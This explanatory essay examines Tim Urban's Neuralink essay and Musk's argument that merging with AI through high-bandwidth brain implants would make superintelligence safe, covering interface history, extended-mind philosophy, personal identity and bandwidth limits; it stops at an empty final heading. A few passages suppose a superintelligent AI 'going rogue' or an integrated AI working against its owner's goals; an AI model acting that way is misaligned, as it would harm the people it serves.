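# Tim Urban's "Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future" and the case for merging with AI

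## What the essay says and how it was received

In April 2017 the American blogger Tim Urban published *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay of about 38,000 words, on his site Wait But Why. It is about Neuralink, a new brain-implant company started by Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket maker SpaceX. Urban explains how brain implants work, what Neuralink hopes to build, and Musk's largely non-medical reason for starting the company. Musk expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. He thinks people would be safer if a fast enough implant linked them to that AI so closely that it counted as part of them and not as a tool or a separate agent. This kind of link is usually called merging.

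When the essay appeared, the public knew little about Neuralink. Bailey (2017), in *Zuckerberg and Musk Aim to Make Telepathy a Reality*, reported that Musk had announced the company the month before and that it was working on a "neural lace", an idea seemingly taken from the science-fiction novels of Iain M. Banks. Facebook had announced a plan that same week to let people type 100 words a minute directly from the brain, without surgery. Bailey said he would try Facebook's device first.

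Musk had earlier come across Urban's blog and invited him to cover his companies, and Urban responded with a series of very long posts. The Neuralink essay opens with a phone call which, Urban admits, may not have happened quite as he tells it. In Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs*, he told the critic Virginia Heffernan more plainly that Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, got in touch and offered him the same access as before. Urban then interviewed Musk and the seven other members of the founding team. They included Paul Merolla, who had been lead chip designer on a brain-inspired computing programme at IBM, and Flip Sabes and Tim Gardner, who had both left tenured university posts to join. The engineers disliked questions about the distant future, and Urban compares himself to someone pestering the builders of the steam engine about aeroplanes. For that part of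 the story he relied on Musk, on his friend Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist, and on Ramez Naam, a novelist with 19 software patents whose Nexus trilogy is about brain implants.

Heffernan asked Urban whether he had taken money from Musk. Urban said he had not, and that there was no contract. Neuralink read the text before publication, but only to catch errors and trade secrets. Urban added that he probably would not have written about the company if he had been very critical of it. The essay is therefore a good record of what Musk and his colleagues believed in 2017, but a poor source for the case against them. The people Urban quotes disagree about how long the work will take, but none of them disputes its aim.

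### Brain–computer interfaces in 2017

A brain–computer interface (BCI; Urban writes "brain-machine interface") is a device that records or stimulates nerve cells so that a brain and a computer can exchange signals. In 2017, engineers designing devices to record neurons had to trade off coverage, precision and the need for surgery. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but each one picks up the blurred, combined activity of millions or billions of neurons. Urban likens them to microphones against the outer wall of a baseball stadium. A fine needle about 50 micrometres from a neuron can record that neuron clearly, but it picks up almost nothing else, and a surgeon has to implant it.

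Several of the most striking BCIs of the time used a four-millimetre-square grid of 100 needle-shaped electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that directs movement. When researchers ask a paralysed person to try to move an arm, neurons there still fire, and each neuron fires more for certain movements. A computer records which electrodes are active as the person tries to move in many directions and at many speeds, until it can translate new activity into cursor movements.

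Cochlear implants work the other way round. A microphone sits on the ear, a processor turns sound into electrical pulses, and electrodes in the inner ear pass the pulses to the auditory nerve. Most had about 16 electrodes, and Urban says matching the richness of natural hearing would take 3,500, but they still let deaf people follow speech and hold conversations. The Argus II, an early retinal implant, had 60 sensors in place of a retina's roughly one million neurons. Deep brain stimulation, the third established kind, sends small currents through one or two wires to reduce Parkinson's tremors, among other uses. No human brain had held more than a couple of hundred electrodes at once, so most of what the essay goes on to describe is extrapolation from devices with few electrodes.

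### The six parts

Before he gets to Neuralink, Urban spends Part 1 on a history of humanity, which he pictures as a giant called the "Human Colossus". Language let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation started from the knowledge of the ones before it. Writing, printing and the internet let people store more knowledge and share it faster, until humanity began to function as one organism with individual brains as its nerve cells. Economic forces push this organism to keep inventing, and its current project is a computer that can think. The metaphor supports a later point in the essay, that nobody can tell the Colossus to stop if nobody is steering it.

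Part 2 covers the anatomy of the brain and how little anyone understands of it. The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman tells his students that if everything they need to know about the brain is a mile, the field has walked about three inches. Part 3 covers the BCIs that already existed. Part 4 sets out Neuralink's two largest obstacles, which are interface bandwidth (how much neural signal a device can record or deliver per second) and implanting a device without opening the skull. Urban also offers a theory of how Musk builds companies, in which each one sells a product that covers its costs while it tries to produce the breakthrough that will lead a whole industry to follow. Neuralink's first product was to be a treatment for severe brain injuries such as stroke.

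Part 5 imagines life after the breakthrough, when people have a whole-brain interface that Urban nicknames the "wizard hat". This BCI links nearly all of the brain to computers and to other brains. People share thoughts without words, and a hiker lets her husband see the view through her eyes. Naam helped Urban sort ways of looking up facts into four levels, from seeing text in the mind's eye to downloading *Moby Dick* and understanding it as if one had read it. Naam thinks the highest level will take a very long time to reach, if it ever happens.

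The same part of the Wait But Why essay lists four dangers. Trolls and extremist recruiters would have a new medium. Brain implants could crash like computers, but a brain can't be replaced. Hackers could steal thoughts and memories. Worst, hackers could insert thoughts, so that a person might change her vote without knowing that someone else had caused it. Urban spends a few hundred words on these dangers, then replies that new technology has nearly always helped more people than it has hurt, and that a "brain security" industry will develop to handle the rest. He is generalizing from cars, aeroplanes and the internet. This reasoning is in tension with Part 6, where he argues that an AI smarter than its makers is a new kind of thing and that the normal rules may not apply to it.

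### The argument for merging

Part 6, "The Great Merger", alternates between Musk's words and Urban's explanations of them. The argument can be laid out in order as six premises.

1. *Someone will build superintelligent AI, whatever anyone else says.* In 2015 Musk had told Urban that people shouldn't build it. Two years later he said that his warnings had clearly had no effect, so he would have to help develop it in a good way.

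2. *An AI that is separate from people and far more intelligent than they are is dangerous to them.* Musk names two ways for this to go wrong: a small group monopolises the AI, or the AI "goes rogue". Urban supports the second with the record of human beings, who do most of their damage to other animals without any malice, simply by pursuing their own ends. In Musk's view people who do not merge can expect at best the life of a house cat.

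3. *Bandwidth determines how far a person can be integrated with an AI.* Musk uses "bandwidth" loosely, for the speed of exchange between person and machine. Someone typing with two thumbs is so slow, he says, that the AI will just "go by itself". The slower the exchange, the more separate the AI remains.

4. *Implants can raise bandwidth by orders of magnitude, and can do so in time.* The second half matters as much as the first. Musk does not want superintelligence to get far ahead of the implants, and he gave the slowness of genetics as his reason for choosing this branch of biotechnology over that one.

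5. *With enough integration, the AI is you.* It would serve as a third layer of the mind, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the older, emotional parts of the brain. When it solved a problem, its owner would say "I got it", much as she now says that she is hungry and not that her limbic system is.

6. *Billions of merged people would check one another and tie AI to human will.* Musk imagines billions of "human-AI symbiotes" who make decisions about the future together. Urban told Heffernan that one Superman on Earth is a worry, while a billion of them balance each other out.

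If all six premises hold, hastening better BCIs is a way of making AI safer, which is why Musk says he started Neuralink. The two dangers in premise 2 have different remedies. Musk's remedy for monopoly is for many people to have comparable power. He had also founded OpenAI with Sam Altman for this purpose, at that time as a non-profit laboratory that would publish its discoveries for anyone to use. Spreading power does less to protect people from an AI that escapes control. If billions of people each owned a powerful AI that was still separate from them, they might be safe from a dictator but still in danger from the AIs, so this part of the argument depends mostly on premise 5.

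Urban pointed out to Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than a person. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but said it would improve matters and was "directionally correct", and he asked why anyone would go in any other direction. This claim is much more modest than the one in the six premises, and therefore harder to refute. It requires only that each increase in bandwidth make things somewhat safer than they would otherwise have been, even if the AI never becomes fully a part of anyone. Musk's question also assumes that no other use of the same money and talent would do more good, which the essay never argues for.

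Readers often confuse Musk's views with Urban's. Premises 3 to 5 are Musk's, and he states them with confidence. Urban is less sure. He says that premise 5 "makes sense on paper", and that one night he suddenly understood how the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain this to a friend the next day, they both ended up confused. He compares the idea to relativity, which seems intuitive only for a second. He ends up somewhere between believing it and taking Musk's word for it, partly on the ground that Musk knows how to colonise Mars. That is a reason to listen to Musk, but it is hardly evidence about minds. Urban is more comfortable with premise 6. Much of the reasoning for it is his own, and he says that it makes "intuitive sense" to him, though he concedes that nobody really knows what kinds of AI will exist by then.

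### Reception

Early commentators focused more on the device than on the essay's argument. Fortune's *Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2017) was a video debate from 24 April about whether the company was Silicon Valley hubris or *The Matrix* in real life. The technology journalist Antonio Regalado attacked the essay's timetable. Christopher Markou (2017), a doctoral candidate in law at Cambridge, calls Urban a genius and his explainer "brilliant", but considers the company "probably a bad idea". His article, *This company wants to wire up your brain to the internet*, appeared on the World Economic Forum's website, though he was writing for himself and not for the Forum.

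Markou shares some of Urban's worries, especially hacking, and adds others. Surgeons would be operating on healthy people for non-medical reasons, which differs legally and ethically from treating epilepsy. Governments, insurers and advertisers would want access to the implant, and a state might one day make it compulsory from birth. Urban's list of dangers covers malfunctions, trolls, terrorists and hackers, but not respectable institutions acting within the law. Markou does not discuss the danger from superintelligent AI, so he weighs the risks of the implant without the benefit that Musk cares about most.

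Urban was still "super excited" about Neuralink when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2022. Fridman told him that the essay was the sort of writing that changes how people think about a thing. Urban called Neuralink Musk's most ambitious project, more so than colonising Mars, because it would change what a person is. But he also called it "a maybe", and thought that Musk and his engineers would be the first to agree. He gave better odds to the medical goals, such as treating paralysis and Parkinson's disease. He dwelt on the examples of music played straight into the auditory cortex and groups of people thinking together without words. He did not mention protection from AI in his answer, though it had been the whole point of Part 6.

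That part of the essay has been discussed longest among people who work on or worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its users or humanity want. For *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a proper explanation of how such interfaces might help, and at first found nothing satisfactory, even after asking on the forum LessWrong and on a Discord server for AI researchers. A commenter then recommended Urban's essay as the best argument of its kind they had seen, but warned that it was long and said it had not convinced them. niplav read it and added it to the post as the "most thorough argument", but was not convinced either, mainly because the essay never makes clear how the merging is supposed to work.

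## What it would mean for an AI to be part of a person

niplav's complaint, that the essay never makes clear how the merging would work, applies mostly to premise 5, that with enough integration "the AI is you". Suppose an architect wants to know whether a roof will hold. She might use an AI, which means asking it, reading the answer and deciding what to do. She might think alongside one. Naam describes this possibility in the Wait But Why essay: a person imagines something, and a computer that is better at predicting how physical objects behave fills in the constraints. The exchange could be fast and wordless, but it would still have two parties. Or she might be the AI, in the sense that she has no impression of having asked anyone and the answer is simply something she has worked out. Musk means this last relation. He told Urban that the AI would not be "some thing that you offload to".

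A better implant clearly could let someone think alongside a machine instead of typing questions to it. It is much less clear that further improvements of the same kind would lead to her being the machine.

### The tertiary layer

Musk's phrase "digital tertiary layer" covers a claim about hardware and a claim about experience. The hardware claim is that the whole-brain interface would be a new physical part of the brain, added to the limbic system (emotion and drives) and the cortex (thought). The claim about experience is that people would feel the information flowing through the implant as part of themselves. Urban reasons that people are aware of the information flowing through their cortex (what they see, remember and think) rather than the tissue itself, and that they would be aware of the implant's information in the same way. However, the AI that produced this information would run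 in the cloud, in a company's data centre, even if the electrodes could be considered part of the person's head.

Musk's comparison of "I got it" with "I'm hungry" is supposed to close this gap. It does show that a process can be mine even though I didn't choose it and don't know how it works. But the limbic system and the cortex developed together in one body, and hunger is about what that body needs. The AI would already have been trained by other people for their own purposes. Unlike the limbic system, it would also be a smarter rival to the cortex. People don't even claim everything their own brains produce. A man trying to quit smoking may say that a craving came over him, disowning it even though his limbic system has had a fast connection to his cortex all his life.

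Urban had trouble holding on to the idea that an AI could be part of him. He kept picturing a voice in his head, or a system he could think together with, and each time the AI seemed to be communicating with him rather than to be part of him. The idea first made sense to him after he had been rereading Musk's quotations. Urban's comparison of the idea with relativity is too generous to Musk, because physicists can derive the strange behaviour of time from stated assumptions and check it with clocks, while neither Musk nor Urban explains how to check whether an AI had become part of someone.

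### Phones, notebooks and the extended mind

Musk also argues that merging is already well under way. He says that one person with a laptop can out-calculate an Empire State Building full of people with calculators, and that someone who leaves a phone at home feels as if a limb were missing, so phone owners are cyborgs. Urban adds that a phone carries thoughts from one brain to another, just as vocal cords do, and that it shouldn't matter whether the equipment sits inside or outside the skull. On this view, an implant only improves a connection people already have.

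Two decades earlier, Clark and Chalmers (1998) had made a more careful argument of this kind in *The Extended Mind*, which proposes that the mind extends beyond the skin and skull. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their case into an argument about thinking and a more contentious one about beliefs. The argument about thinking compares three players of a game like Tetris. One rotates the falling shapes in her head, another presses a button to rotate them on the screen, and a third, in the future, has an implant that does the rotating. If the implant's rotation counts as thinking, the button's location outside the head is not enough reason to deny that its rotation does too.

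The argument about beliefs concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what other people would remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his counterpart Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because his notes play the same role as Inga's memory. They apply this only to sources that meet certain conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and accepts what he reads there without checking. He also wrote the entries because he had once accepted them, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

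By these standards Musk's cyborg claim is only partly right. The contact list in a phone might well be part of its owner's memory. Web search results are a poor candidate, because she has never seen them before and, if she is careful, doesn't believe all of them.

Critics of the extended mind reply that ink marks mean something only because people interpret them, whereas thoughts seem to need no reader. They add that Otto discovers what he "believes" by looking, as he would read a street sign, and that his brain still decides when to open the notebook. An implant would weaken the objection about looking, because it could deliver the address without Otto having to perceive anything. But the question of who is in charge becomes harder when a capable AI replaces the notebook. In *The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, Otto moves his notes to a laptop on which his nephew has installed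 a search program. A program that Otto didn't write then already affects which of his "beliefs" he finds, and a superintelligent AI would do far more than search.

Clark and Chalmers allow that, in principle, one person's mental states could partly consist of another's, as in an unusually interdependent couple. A wife who tracks all her husband's appointments may then be part of his memory, but she still has plans of her own. So even if their argument succeeds, an AI could be part of someone's mind without wanting what that person wants.

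Whether a device counts as part of a patient can still matter a good deal to her. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) consider someone with Alzheimer's who relies on a memory aid. The aid has arguably made her more autonomous if it is an extension of her own thinking, but if it isn't, she now depends on a machine to think.

### Naam's four levels

The four levels of access to knowledge that Naam and Urban worked out are a useful test of premise 5. At level 1 a person wants a fact and the answer appears as text in her mind's eye. This is a web search whose results are displayed in her mind, and nobody would say that she had become the search engine. At level 2 she knows the answer a second after she asks, without reading anything, much as if she had remembered it. At level 3 she knows it the moment she wants it and can't tell whether it came from the cloud or from her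 own brain.

Level 3 is the best case for saying that the cloud has become part of a person, because she can't distinguish downloaded facts from remembered ones. But the cloud only supplies facts, and the desire to know them still comes from her. Because downloaded facts seem like her own memories, she also can't tell when someone has altered them.

At level 4 she downloads *Moby Dick* and understands it as if she had read it, with opinions about its themes, but those opinions may not be hers. If an AI worked out an interpretation and delivered it, she now holds the AI's view of Captain Ahab, even if it feels like her own. If instead the download changed her brain so that she could form a view herself, she understands the book and the AI has taught her very quickly. The AI is not part of her in either case. The levels measure how smoothly information reaches a person, and even perfectly smooth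 delivery doesn't settle who did the thinking. Musk's "I got it" is about a machine that reasons and solves problems, which is much harder to absorb than a library.

### What implant users report

There is now some evidence of how implants feel to the people who have them. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person with a Neuralink implant in January 2024. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, that Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. He moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. In The Debrief's *Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink’s First Brain Interface Recipient, Reflects on Neurotechnology*, he said that the device is better than he had expected. He told Fortune (2025) that he can't feel the chip, and that if he lost his memory he wouldn't believe anyone who said he had one.

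Researchers aim for roughly this. Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist who has run several BCI trials, said in Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* that the best devices should feel as natural as voluntary movement. He sometimes judges a device by how little its user can say about how they control it. Nathan Copeland, whose implants send sensations of touch into his brain, told MIT Technology Review that some of these didn't clearly match anything he had felt before his injury, but that they have become "second nature". When asked whether he is a cyborg, he said yes in the broadest sense, mostly because he likes saying it.

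These reports support part of Musk's prediction, since people do stop noticing the equipment. But people can stop noticing something, as they do a dental filling, without feeling that it is part of themselves. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the device he describes carries Arbaugh's intentions out to a computer. It has never given him a chess move he disliked and left him feeling that the idea was his own. No one has yet had the experience that premise 5 depends on.

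Even if someone did have this feeling, it would not show that the AI shared her goals. Urban's own list of dangers includes a hacker who inserts thoughts that the victim takes for her own. Those thoughts would pass the "I got it" test while serving the hacker. Conversely, an old friend may want exactly what you want without being part of you. Even a real part of the self can work against a person's goals. In Urban's example, his limbic system pushes him to procrastinate while his cortex pushes him to work. The conflict feels internal, but he still may not get any work done. If an AI joined the mind in the same way as the limbic system, its conflicts with its owner would feel internal too, and the AI might still prevail.

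### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider, who wrote *Artificial You* (2019), worries about what happens if merging with AI succeeds. She argued in the Financial Times that year that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind" (reported in The Next Web, 2019). Her example, quoted in a news item about her article, comes from a Greg Egan story in which a chip called the jewel sits in a person's head from birth and by adulthood has learned to mimic her thoughts and behaviour. Schneider supposes that the jewel works perfectly and asks whether you are your brain or your jewel. She doubts that the jewel could ever be you.

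The answer depends on what a person is. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book, sets out the main theories. If you are your brain and body, replacing the brain with chips ends your life. If you are a pattern of memories and other psychological features, you might continue in a different material. Some philosophers hold that there is no self, in which case merging can neither kill you nor help you survive.

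The inventor Ray Kurzweil defends the pattern view by pointing to gradual change. His body constantly replaces its molecules, even those in long-lived neurons, yet he is still here. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. If this natural replacement does no harm, slow replacement by engineers might be harmless too. Schneider answers that a pattern can be copied. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He finds himself still lying in the scanner, as ill as before, while the android goes off to live his life. Both have his pattern, but they can't both be him. One might add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner would then be the real Jake, but uploading would not be a way to survive.

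This objection defeats uploading more clearly than it defeats gradual change inside one skull, where no second Jake ever appears. Uploading is also quite different from what Musk described to Urban, since his tertiary layer is added to the old brain, which stays in place. Turner and Schneider recommend that devices supplement intact brain tissue rather than replace it, but they warn that a sufficiently radical supplement might still end the person.

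That warning is hard to dismiss when the AI is superintelligent. If the AI did only a small part of a person's thinking, she would survive, but most of what the AI did would have little to do with her. If it did nearly all the thinking, her brain would contribute almost nothing to what "she" decided, and we could just as well say that the AI had acquired her. Her saying that nothing had changed wouldn't settle whether she had survived, because a replacement with her memories would say the same. Turner and Schneider therefore advise humility about all these theories. They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute, as drug companies disclose medical risks.

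### What others mean by "merge"

Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk, uses the word "merge" much more loosely. His 2017 blog post *The Merge* says that the merge has already started, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. It could go further through electrodes in the brain, or people "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". His reason, which is close to Musk's, is that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it is better to be one team. But a close friend is still somebody else, so Altman is hoping for shared loyalties, which don't require premise 5.

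His examples don't show shared loyalties either. The algorithms behind the feeds optimise for what their creators tell them to, and Altman admits that he found them very hard to resist. Both he and Musk call our relationship with phones merging, though Musk thinks the phone gives its owner superpowers and Altman thinks the owner takes orders from it. Hudson (2017), in a reply to the post, doubted that any merge had begun and noted that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that humanity would disappear even in Altman's good outcome. Altman was still using the word in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in The Nation, 2026).

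Musk's emphasis also shifted. When he presented Neuralink's first device in July 2019, he said that people would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign, and that a fast enough implant would give them "the option of merging with AI". An implant might reduce the danger of being left behind simply by making people more capable, whether or not the AI became part of them. The futurologist Ian Pearson, who agrees with Musk that merging is the safe course, told Verdict that the brain's structure doesn't let a few points of contact reach all of its areas. That is a problem for anyone who wants to join a third layer to the whole mind.

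Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, is trying to reach more of the brain in a different way. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported in August 2025 that investors valued it at $850 million before it had fully launched. It announced itself publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and others. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and it says on its hiring page that it will connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that proteins in the neurons would make their activity visible to ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain.

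Despite the company's name, its backers describe something closer to using an AI than to being one. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) calls brain–computer interfaces a natural way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI". Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that people need a way to use very capable AI to be more creative and understand things better. He expects the work to take many years. When the company launched, no gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through a human brain.

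## Bandwidth: how fast people and implants can communicate

Premise 3 is that the speed of exchange between a person and an AI determines how far the two can merge. Premise 4 is that implants can raise this speed by orders of magnitude, and soon enough to matter. Musk was still arguing this way in September 2026, when he told CCTV Finance, a channel of China's state broadcaster, that people and machines exchange information too slowly even if AI turns out to be friendly. In the Chinese text of the interview, reproduced in Chen's *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (2026), he puts the peak human rate at about 100 bits per second and the rate between computers at a trillion. He adds that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines. National Business Daily's short report on the same interview, *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), also quotes him as saying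 that, for an AI that fast, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. This comparison is missing from the longer text.

Musk's claim about alignment matters only if implants can make people much faster, and that depends on what one means by "bandwidth".

### Three meanings of "bandwidth"

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. Interface bandwidth is a property of the device and depends on the number, coverage and precision of its electrodes. Decodable neural information is what a computer can work out from the device's signal. The information rate is how much the person chooses, confirms and expresses per second.

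Suppose a paralysed woman uses an implant to ask for water. The electrodes pick up the firing of several hundred neurons, from which a computer might work out that she is preparing the word "water", that she is tired and that something outside the window has caught her attention. She meant to communicate only the first. More electrodes would give the computer more signal, and probably better guesses, but wouldn't necessarily give her more to say. Jiang calls the assumption that all three quantities rise together the "BCI I/O myth" (I/O is input and output).

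The number of working electrodes and the user's speed can move in opposite directions. In May 2024 Neuralink reported that some of the electrode threads in Arbaugh's brain had pulled out of place, leaving him with fewer working electrodes and slower control of his cursor. Its engineers rewrote the software that interpreted the remaining signals, and he was soon faster than before the threads moved. He reached 8 bits per second in a test of selecting squares on a grid.

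### The ten-bit estimate

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of human performance spanning most of a century to try to establish how high the information rate can go. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a rate in bits per second is the number of such questions that a person's behaviour answers each second.

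Their main example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Each letter of English text adds only about one bit of information, because a reader can often guess the next letter. A keyboard with 30 keys could convey about five bits per keystroke if all keys were equally likely. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and they slow down drastically when they have to type random letters. The force of each keystroke doesn't count as information because it doesn't change the text.

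A narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys only 13 bits per second, calculated the same way, so the typist's fingers are probably not the main limit. Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which movement hardly matters. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, covers her eyes and then solves it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. A memory champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached nearly 18 bits per second.

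The senses are much faster. One colour-detecting cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and conclude that people take in about 100 million times as much information as they act on.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life they could express if they had a faster way to communicate. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if she could have them all at once, but she has them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and they say he might as well use a telephone.

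The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who did not work on the study, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around this speed limit. He also said that nobody really knows why it exists. Meister, too, considers people's inability to think several thoughts in parallel a deep mystery. Since the cause is unknown, the limit might turn out to be removable, but Musk has not explained how a connection to the outside world would remove it. More electrodes won't help if the limit is on how fast people form thoughts rather than how fast they transmit them.

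### What a perfect channel would add

The same difficulty appears in Urban's essay, which reproduces a graph by Cerf that puts thinking at 30 bits per second. Urban argues that thinking is much faster than talking or typing, which he says are like drinking a milkshake through a syringe needle. But if a person can already express 10 bits per second, a perfect channel for her thoughts would let her communicate only three times as fast.

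Urban's essay is an example of how little this narrows the gap with machines. It has about 38,000 words, or about 190,000 bits at five characters a word and one bit a character.

| Rate | Time to transmit the essay |
|---|---|
| Typing, 10 bits per second | 5 hours 17 minutes |
| Thinking on Cerf's graph, 30 bits per second | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Musk's peak human rate, 100 bits per second | 32 minutes |
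| Musk's rate between computers, a trillion bits per second | 0.19 millionths of a second |

Saving three and a half hours would help a writer, but Musk argued that an AI will "go by itself" if its owner is too slow. By his own numbers, the writer at her fastest would still be ten billion times slower than the machine. He promised Urban an improvement of "many orders of magnitude", and going from 10 to 100 bits per second is an improvement of only one.

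None of these figures is precise. Zheng and Meister's table includes a study of speech in 17 languages that found 39 bits per second, which is more than Cerf's figure for thinking. This is probably because researchers measure different things, not because people talk faster than they think. The speech study counts syllables and allows for only a little of the context that makes them predictable, while the typing estimate assumes a reader who uses much more of it. If each letter of the narrator's English carried three bits instead of one, her 13 bits per second would become about 40 at the same speaking speed. The table also gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, the latter measured over half a second. The threefold gain is therefore an illustration rather than a measurement. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of about ten, far less than the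 factor of billions that the argument for merging requires.

Musk also replies that implants would improve the quality of communication as well as its speed. He told Urban that language is a lossy compression of thought. He said he could picture a bouquet of flowers very clearly but would need many words to give anyone even an approximation of it. Two people with implants, he argued, could exchange the concept itself.

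A mental picture may contain less detail than he thinks. People feel that their whole field of view is sharp and colourful, but a few degrees from the centre of gaze they can barely make out letters. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene they were just looking at. A mental image of a bouquet might be just as vague if someone asked how many petals each flower had.

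Compression is also less of a handicap than Musk suggests. As Jiang points out, a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. "The usual, please" contains very little information, but it is enough for a barman who knows the customer. An AI that knew its user well could likewise do a lot with a few spoken words, which require no surgery.

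### Signals that nobody chose to send

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the ten-bit figure leaves out unconscious motor control. Jiang's discussion of the Rubik's cube illustrates this. The figure covers only the few decisions a skilled solver makes each second, such as which face to turn next. It leaves out how she places her fingers, steadies her grip, coordinates many muscles and corrects for what she feels during each turn.

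This omission matters to anyone designing a robotic arm, because a user who can control speed and grip continuously is much better off than one who can choose only "left", "right" or "stop". Such control helps Musk's case less, because an AI can learn almost nothing about what someone wants it to do from the exact tension in her fingers.

Jiang expects better implants to also detect attention, fatigue, emotion, a sense of having made an error, and actions that a person is considering but hasn't chosen. An AI could use these signals to learn about its owner far faster than she could explain herself. I/O in this broader sense might grow by orders of magnitude. Premise 3 could then hold despite the ten-bit limit, because the AI could observe more without the person having to express more.

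But these signals are evidence about her, and she hasn't endorsed them. A word may be active in her brain because she is trying not to say it, and she may prepare an action and then cancel it. On Jiang's account, a decoded state becomes something she has communicated only when she recognises and authorises it, which she can do only at a limited rate.

Musk accepted a similar condition when Urban asked whether everyone would be able to read his thoughts. Musk said no, because "you would have to will it". If information leaves a person's brain only when they will it, it can leave no faster than they can will things. A person might give their own AI a standing permission that they give to nobody else. The AI could then receive much more, but most of this would be information the person had never decided to share.

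There is still a good case for building implants with high interface bandwidth. Brain activity is noisy and spread over many regions, so a computer may need an enormous amount of raw signal to recover a slow message reliably. This helps explain the interest in companies such as Paradromics, which is developing a high-data-rate implant and so has a commercial stake in the claim that data rates matter. In September 2026 it announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to speak in real time. She answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

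Getting back to the speed of a telephone call is a huge gain for someone who has lost her speech, but no gain for someone who can already talk. The rates that Zheng and Meister report for earlier implants are also below those of healthy people. One implant decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed.

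Researchers have since made speech implants far more dependable. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used one independently every day for two years. Neuralink has demonstrated an implant that turns imagined speech into an imitation of the patient's voice from before the illness, though Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the company has not yet published peer-reviewed data. These devices restore speech, but none of these results shows a user exceeding the speaking ability of healthy people.

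### From 500 neurons to a million

Premise 4 also depends on the hardware arriving in time. In 2017 the best devices recorded about 500 neurons at once, and Neuralink's team told Urban that a world-changing interface would record a million. That is 2,000 times as many, or about 11 doublings.

If the number of neurons that can be recorded at once doubled every 18 months, about the rate for transistors on a chip under Moore's law, the 11 doublings needed to reach a million neurons would take 16 years, until around 2034. But the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording had looked at five decades of recordings in animals and found that the number doubled only every 7.4 years. At the pace of this "Stevenson's Law", engineers would need 81 years to reach a million neurons, which is the end of the century, and would not be able to record every neuron in the brain, as the whole-brain interface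 would, until 2225. Some of the people Urban spoke to thought that 100,000 neurons would be enough for a wide range of very useful devices. That needs fewer than eight doublings, but would still take 57 years at the slower pace.

Urban wrote that the breakthrough would be whatever made Stevenson's Law look more like Moore's, and that it hadn't happened yet. Since then, the number of electrodes in human implants has grown much faster than Stevenson's Law but slower than Moore's. The record was a couple of hundred in 2017, and Arbaugh's implant of January 2024 has 1,024. That is a fivefold increase in just under seven years, or one doubling about every three years. If the number of recorded neurons grew at the same pace from 500, it would reach a million in the late 2040s. This estimate is rough, because it rests on two data points and an electrode may pick up several neurons or none.

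### Whether implants can arrive in time

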